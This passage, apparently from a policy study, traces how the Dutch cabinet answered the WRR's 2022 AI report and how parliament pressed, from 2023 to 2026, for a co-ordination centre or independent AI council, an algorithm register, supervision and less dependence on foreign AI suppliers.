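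The cabinet also did not offer the analysis of legal gaps that the Rathenau Institute had recommended. It did report that the justice ministry had commissioned research into what the term "personal data" covers, which could help with the problem Bits of Freedom had described with profiles. It promised no change to the complaint-based equality law that worried the human rights institute.

### The coalition as the remedy

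The cabinet named the AI Coalition in its answers to seven of the eleven recommendations: those on learning in government, public understanding, the AI identity, training, civil society, AI diplomacy and co-ordination. In its answer on surveillance and concentrated power, it cited AiNed as a way to put the Netherlands among the leading countries in AI, reasoning that stronger Dutch skills would reduce dependence on foreign technology companies. That may be true, but the cabinet was answering a recommendation about corporate power partly with an investment programme for competitiveness.

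Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, had signalled this approach at a coalition event on 13 April 2022. She saw "a large role" for the coalition as a place where professionals, researchers, activists and policymakers learn together and hold one another to account, according to *ECP Deelnemersspecial* (2022), a presentation by RADIO, the government's digital training academy.

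Some of the coalition's work fit the recommendations well. The coalition and the national library had developed the AI Parade, a travelling programme of debates, workshops and exhibitions. The programme reached people outside schools and workplaces, whom the WRR had criticised the Action Plan for neglecting.

The response addressed the WRR's concerns about civil society much less well. The cabinet repeated the WRR's concern that organisations representing workers, patients and people in poverty knew too little about AI, and pointed to the coalition's online courses for care workers, teachers and the creative industry. Those courses help people who use AI at work, but they do not give a patients' group the staff or knowledge to challenge a hospital. A working group of the Social and Economic Council, in which unions and employers advise the government, came closer to addressing the concern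 because it included workers' organisations. The cabinet announced no fund for the other groups. Under the coalition's 2019 terms, a tenants' union would have had to pay a fee and supply staff time to participate fully.

In the covering letter, the Dutch cabinet wrote that contextualisation and engagement took place mainly through public-private partnerships. By relying on the coalition for both, the cabinet left much of the work to the organisation whose plans the WRR had asked the government to steer.

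### The AI unit that ministries could not agree on

In the published annex, the cabinet saw value in more co-ordination and described a new committee of officials, but did not say outright that it had rejected a ministerial subcommittee. Officials at the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote in an internal note to Adriaansens of 30 September, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'* (2022), that the cabinet had chosen when it took office not to create a new subcommittee. They gave no reason for that choice.

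The note also describes a smaller plan, included in a draft of the reply, for an "AI unit" that would follow up the WRR's advice on co-ordination. Senior officials from the ministries discussed the draft on 31 August and could not agree on the unit's form and staffing. The economic affairs ministry then changed the passages, and the unit does not appear in the published reply. The ministry's officials did not record which ministries objected, but wrote that talks on stronger co-ordination would continue. The dispute therefore seems to have been about who would supply the staff and where they would be based.

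Parliament saw the internal note only after the reply. Since 20 September, parliament had required a decision note with such letters. On 18 October, Adriaansens (2022) explained that her ministry had mistakenly not prepared one, and she sent the internal note instead.

According to the note, the reply to the proposal for more joint discussion among ministers went to the cabinet without first going to the existing ministerial subcommittee for administration and justice. Officials skipped the subcommittee because the minister for foreign trade had not yet seen the letter. They telephoned the ministries instead, and all advised approval.

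The Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, a committee of directors-general from nearly all ministries, took the place of the centre. It had started work in the summer of 2022 and would advise the existing subcommittees and the cabinet on digital matters in general. For AI, the cabinet promised a regular meeting of all ministries to exchange news and knowledge. Officials would also gather information from government agencies, supervisors and outside parties such as the AI Coalition, and follow relevant research and policy.

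This covered the first function of the WRR's centre, a platform where government organisations could meet, and a little of the second, a source of knowledge. The cabinet did not promise a yearly survey of AI for parliament to discuss, a council of outside experts or an independent position. It named no staff or budget for the new consultation. Disagreements between ministries about AI would go first to the committee of directors-general, where the ministries had just failed to agree on the AI unit.

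## Parliament's verdict and Dutch policy since, 2023 to 2026

The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) debated the cabinet's reply on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only four members of the digital affairs committee took part, while the main chamber debated the country's slavery past. They disagreed about whether the reply contained anything new, and especially about the missing co-ordination centre.

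### The debate of January 2023

Van Weerdenburg, of the right-wing populist PVV, was the harshest critic. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the transcript of the debate, records her calling the cabinet's reply an evasive manoeuvre and an "empty shell". She had wanted an implementation plan with dates, and complained that the cabinet had answered almost every recommendation by saying that the matter was on an agenda, that work was under way or that it was up to Brussels. She was largely right, since the cabinet had answered seven of the eleven recommendations mainly by pointing to existing work. When Dekker-Abdulaziz, of the governing party D66, reminded her that the government had just launched an algorithm register and a supervisor, Van Weerdenburg conceded that these were real results.

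Van Weerdenburg also questioned the money for public understanding of AI. The cabinet had presented a digital skills budget as part of its answer to the WRR, but she argued that this fund was for people who could not use a computer. Adriaansens replied that people have to know how a computer works before they can use AI. Van Huffelen said that basic skills were part of demystifying AI but not enough. She estimated that four or five million people in the Netherlands could not take part in digital life, so the fund met a real need. It would do little to help people who could already use a computer understand AI.

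Rajkowski, of the governing VVD, agreed with the direction of the reply but wanted the cabinet to move faster. She preferred European ethical rules to Dutch ones, which she thought would add bureaucracy and slow innovation. She also asked about the WRR's idea of an AI licence. Adriaansens answered that the AI Coalition was developing a certificate for professionals who use AI or make decisions about it. The cabinet had not promised this certificate in its written reply.

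Bouchallikh, of the opposition party GroenLinks, wanted a binding human-rights test for algorithms. Van Huffelen assured her that the draft AI Act would require developers of high-risk systems to carry one out. Earlier in the debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked Adriaansens whether a country could protect human rights more strictly than the Act. Adriaansens thought heavier national rules would harm the Dutch position in the long run and wanted to persuade other European countries instead.

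The cabinet's approach made this protection depend on the European timetable. A European amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Why the cabinet wanted no separate centre

Van Weerdenburg asked why the cabinet had commissioned advice from the WRR if it did not intend to follow it. Adriaansens said that the WRR's study and the cabinet's own plans had developed in parallel, and that the government might not have connected them well enough. But she defended the decision on the co-ordination centre.

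Adriaansens first argued that others already did the work. The committee of senior officials connected the ministries, the AI Coalition brought together about 500 organisations, and a new directorate at the data protection authority co-ordinated the supervisors. When Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for a centre to combine economic, social, legal, technical and ethical expertise, Adriaansens said the coalition already did this through its regional hubs. However, the WRR had wanted an independent source of knowledge, and many of the coalition's members develop or sell AI.

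Adriaansens also argued that an outside centre would shift responsibility away from the ministries. This concern is reasonable because ministries might leave difficult problems to a centre that has no power to solve them. But the WRR had proposed placing its centre under one or more ministries and tying it to a ministerial subcommittee. Ministers would have remained responsible for policy, and the centre would have informed them and parliament independently.

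Van Weerdenburg objected that parliament could not see what happened in meetings between officials and had to rely on ministers' letters about them. Adriaansens asked the committee to judge the cabinet's progress reports first, and promised to use them to show progress on the WRR's recommendations. Members would get more information this way, but it would still come from the ministers they were trying to check.

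Van Weerdenburg took the matter to the full House on 28 March 2023. In *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023) asked the government to adopt the WRR's recommendation and report back soon. They argued that the centre could help draw up the broad legislative agenda, which the cabinet had also declined.

The House rejected the motion on 4 April. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), fifteen opposition parties, groups and independent members supported it, from the Socialist Party and GroenLinks to the PVV. The four governing parties, which together held a majority, voted against it, as did the far-right FVD. D66 was one of the governing parties, although Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for an expertise centre in January.

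### From a co-ordination centre to an AI council

Within seven months, members of two governing parties asked for something similar. Van Huffelen had written in the newspaper NRC on 6 September 2023 that she would work on a "rapid response team" of experts from inside and outside government. In October, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023), in *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, cited the WRR's advice on a co-ordination centre and asked for such a team, independent and in place by the end of March 2024. The team would follow new technology, respond quickly and preferably look ahead.

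The House adopted this motion on 24 October with no party voting against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitaliserende overheid* (2023). It also adopted Van Weerdenburg's motion that AI belonged in the portfolio of the minister or state secretary responsible for digitalisation, with only the CDA opposed. Rutte's fourth cabinet had fallen in July, which may have made it easier for the governing parties to ask for more than ministers had offered.

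A team of experts could have done some of the centre's work, but it was a more limited proposal. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski wanted the team to use existing working groups as much as possible. They did not ask for a yearly survey for parliament, practical support for government agencies or a link to a ministerial subcommittee.

Two years later, members still thought the government lacked independent advice. In September 2025, the MPs Kathmann and Six Dijkstra wrote in a motion that the government had a "blind spot" on AI (*Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, 2025). They asked for a council of independent experts that could alert the government to trends, opportunities and risks sooner. The House adopted the motion on 2 October against the advice of Van Marum, the state secretary then responsible for digitalisation.

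Van Marum explained his objection in a letter of 9 December, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He did not want another body to overlap with the WRR, the Social and Economic Council, the Cyber Security Council, two planning agencies and the Court of Audit, which already advised the government on AI. But the WRR had taken almost three and a half years to answer the request of 2018, far too slow for the early warnings that Kathmann and Six Dijkstra wanted. The WRR had also recommended a new body itself, so its existence is a weak argument against creating one.

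Van Marum said he would carry out the motion through the new council for the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (NDS) instead of creating an AI council. The strategy is an agreement between four layers of government and the public service agencies, and AI is one of its priorities. According to the Tweede Kamer letter, the council combines outside experts from business and science with government members who each lead on a priority. As Van Marum argued, this council can connect AI with related subjects such as digital security, but it is not the council of independent experts that the House had requested.

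The NDS council also had the narrow membership that the WRR had criticised in the AI debate. Kathmann (2025) noted in *Motie van het lid Kathmann* that the council included no human-rights organisations and nobody with personal experience of inaccessible digital services. She proposed adding at least one expert on human rights and one on digital inclusion.

In January 2026, while parties were negotiating a new cabinet, more than fifty professors and other experts asked the lead negotiator to include an AI council in the coalition agreement. VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) describes a permanent body with a legal mandate and members from education, science and civil society. Companies would work with the council but have no seats on it. The signatories noted that Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Belgium already had central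 advisory structures for AI, while the Netherlands did not.

Their council would have been more independent than the WRR's proposed centre, but it would mainly have advised the government. The WRR also wanted its centre to help officials in different agencies learn from one another. By December 2025 the cabinet was developing an "AI competence centre" to strengthen expertise within the ministries, which resembles this part of the proposal. The cabinet mentioned it in a letter on foreign policy, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), but did not describe its staff, budget or degree of independence.

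### The algorithm register and the supervisor

The two results that Van Weerdenburg had acknowledged in January 2023 were still at an early stage. Van Huffelen told the committee that registration would become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest, because the government wanted its definitions to match the AI Act. Until then, public bodies would register as many algorithms as possible, starting with those with high risks, such as systems that process personal data or assess people for risk.

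Bouchallikh worried about an exception for law enforcement, where algorithms can restrict people's rights most severely. Van Huffelen answered that the public would be able to see that such an algorithm existed but not all its details, while the supervisor would have full access. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing exactly how a fraud check works can help people evade it. But someone the police wrongly select would have to rely on the supervisor to discover the error.

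The supervisor was a new directorate at the data protection authority, with a budget of €1 million for 2023, rising to €3.6 million in 2024. Bouchallikh cited earlier research that found the authority needed about twice its budget for its existing work. Van Huffelen replied that the authority had enough money for the new task and promised to review this every year.

Rajkowski, who had visited a flower auction that was working on AI to move its carts, argued that a supervisor needs to understand both privacy law and sectors like this one. The WRR had shared this concern, and the cabinet partly addressed it by asking the new directorate to co-ordinate other supervisors as well as enforce privacy law.

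In a December 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet listed the register among the policy tools it had invested in, alongside a framework for using algorithms and a human-rights impact assessment. The letter does not mention the legal duty to register that the cabinet had promised in 2022. The cabinet was also still setting up supervision under the AI Act and a test environment where companies could ask how the Act applied to their products.

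### The AI Coalition and its money

In early 2023 the cabinet still relied heavily on the AI Coalition. Ministers wrote in their answers to *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Van Meenen and colleagues, 2023) that the coalition had organised 22 ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI and help organisations use it. The coalition also offered free courses with certificates. The labs show that the coalition did more than promote business, although helping organisations use AI is different from helping citizens decide whether they want it.

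Ministers put the investment through AiNed at nearly €230 million, although the government had awarded €189 million by July 2024. Adriaansens also mentioned €32.5 million in public money for ROBUST, a long-term research programme on trustworthy and explainable AI, and €80 million for a national laboratory on AI in schools. Some of the new money therefore went to goals that the WRR shared. Supervision still received much less, even considering that AiNed's budget covered several years and the supervisor's only one.

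Van Huffelen began organising other partnerships alongside the AI Coalition. In a letter of 7 July 2023, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), she called AI a true system technology and cited the WRR. She wrote that many organisations did not know how to put AI into practice while following all the rules. She therefore planned a partnership called "AI in action", starting with the universities of applied sciences, and was in talks with municipalities, provinces and water boards. It would work closely with the coalition and spread lessons from existing projects.

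Van Huffelen followed the WRR's advice on contextualisation by recognising that a good invention is not enough if an organisation cannot use it. She also warned that political debate and the number of rules sometimes made organisations too cautious, much as the WRR had warned of a "technophobic" reflex.

A second new partnership dealt with digital ethics. Its five initial members were all public bodies or associations of public bodies, such as the benefits agency UWV and the association of municipalities. These members had useful experience with algorithms, but the partnership still included no organisation of patients, tenants or benefit claimants to question how the members used them.

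The coalition later became less prominent in the government's account of AI policy. In October 2022, the cabinet mentioned it in most of its answers to the WRR, including the one on AI diplomacy. In its foreign-policy letter of December 2025, the cabinet mentioned AiNed but not the coalition.

### Choosing AI as a field, and fields for AI

The WRR had asked the government to choose the fields in which the Netherlands would use AI. In October 2025, the cabinet named digital services, and AI in particular, as one of six markets that its industrial policy would strengthen. It also made AI one of five priority areas for the defence industry. Both decisions concern which industries the Netherlands should build, and leave open whether public support for AI should go first to hospitals, farms or schools.

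Members of parliament came closer to the WRR's question in April 2026, when they debated the European Commission's Apply AI strategy, a plan to speed up the use of AI. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie*, Zwinkels, of the CDA, said that the Commission had named eleven strategic sectors and that the Netherlands could not lead in everything. The WRR had used the same argument to call for a national AI identity.

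In the same debate, Kathmann and Patijn (2026), in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Patijn*, proposed that the responsible ministers draw up a plan for each sector in the strategy by the end of 2026, after consulting the Social and Economic Council, employers and workers. They wanted to protect job security and give workers a say whenever an employer used AI. Their proposal would have put ministers in charge of sector plans and involved trade unions from the start, as the WRR had wanted. But it would not have ranked the sectors, so the government could still have spread its money over all of them.

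In July 2023, Van Huffelen announced that the cabinet would ask the Social and Economic Council about the social and economic effects of digitalisation, and the council published advice on AI and work in 2025. Van Marum later cited that advice as evidence that the government did not need an AI council. But Kathmann and Patijn proposed negotiating how particular sectors would use AI, whereas the Social and Economic Council gave advice on work in general.

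### Competitiveness, public values and dependence

The cabinet kept its 2019 Action Plan after ChatGPT's release. When Dekker-Abdulaziz and colleagues asked whether the plan was still adequate, ministers answered in March 2023 that it remained the basis. For current policy, they referred to newer digital strategies and to the reply to the WRR. This was partly circular, because that reply had relied on existing policy. Ministers also continued to make economic arguments, citing an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that wide adoption of AI could add 1.4% a year to gross domestic product.

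In April 2023, the House asked for a broader approach by adopting a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023). The motion called for a single vision on the use, potential and risks of new products such as generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The cabinet responded with a government-wide vision on generative AI in January 2024. Citing the WRR's call to keep AI in line with society's values, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) also asked the government to encourage research on AI safety, a subject to which the WRR had given less attention.

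According to the Tweede Kamer letter of December 2025, Haroon Sheikh, who co-wrote "Mission AI", has a prominent role in the expert panel that governments created after the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The panel publishes reports intended to improve international understanding of AI's risks.

The same letter best shows how far the cabinet's thinking had changed by the end of 2025. The cabinet used it to reply to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which had recommended keeping European digital laws, limiting the power of large technology companies and building European alternatives. The cabinet fully endorsed the council's analysis. It wanted to counter concentration of power in a few companies, pool the government's purchasing power and map the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. These plans are close to what the WRR had recommended on corporate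 power and control of core digital facilities.

Competitiveness was still a priority. The cabinet described a race between the United States and China, and wanted Europe to catch up. It supported a publicly funded "AI factory" in Groningen, which would help companies, researchers and public bodies develop and test AI. It also considered joining a European plan for much larger computing centres, and wanted simpler European rules, as long as they still achieved their aims. That condition is difficult to guarantee, because a company may save money by dropping a check that protects someone else.

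Most of this is compatible with the WRR's advice, which included strengthening competitiveness through European co-operation. The government's reason for investing has changed more. In 2019 it mainly feared that Dutch companies would fall behind, but by 2025 it also feared that foreign companies and governments would control technology the Netherlands depended on. This newer concern connects economic policy with public values, because a hospital or ministry that cannot change supplier has little power to insist on its own conditions.

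But it leaves out other values. A Dutch or European system can discriminate against a job applicant as easily as an American one, and putting a computing centre in Groningen doesn't give a tenants' union any more influence. The cabinet described Dutch policy as a coherent vision serving responsible AI, democracy and competitiveness together, and the first document it cited for this was still the 2019 Action Plan.

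Concern about dependence grew in 2026. In April, the economic affairs ministry wrote that the Netherlands must not be open to blackmail. The cabinet's international AI strategy, published the same year, acknowledged that the country relied on American suppliers for the most advanced AI. In June, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the Netherlands take the lead in Europe on the computing power, research and talent needed for such AI, so that access would not depend on another country's decisions. Two weeks later, Dassen (2026) called in *Motie van het lid Dassen* for an emergency European summit that summer on AI's effects on the economy and society, which the cabinet had said it saw no need for.
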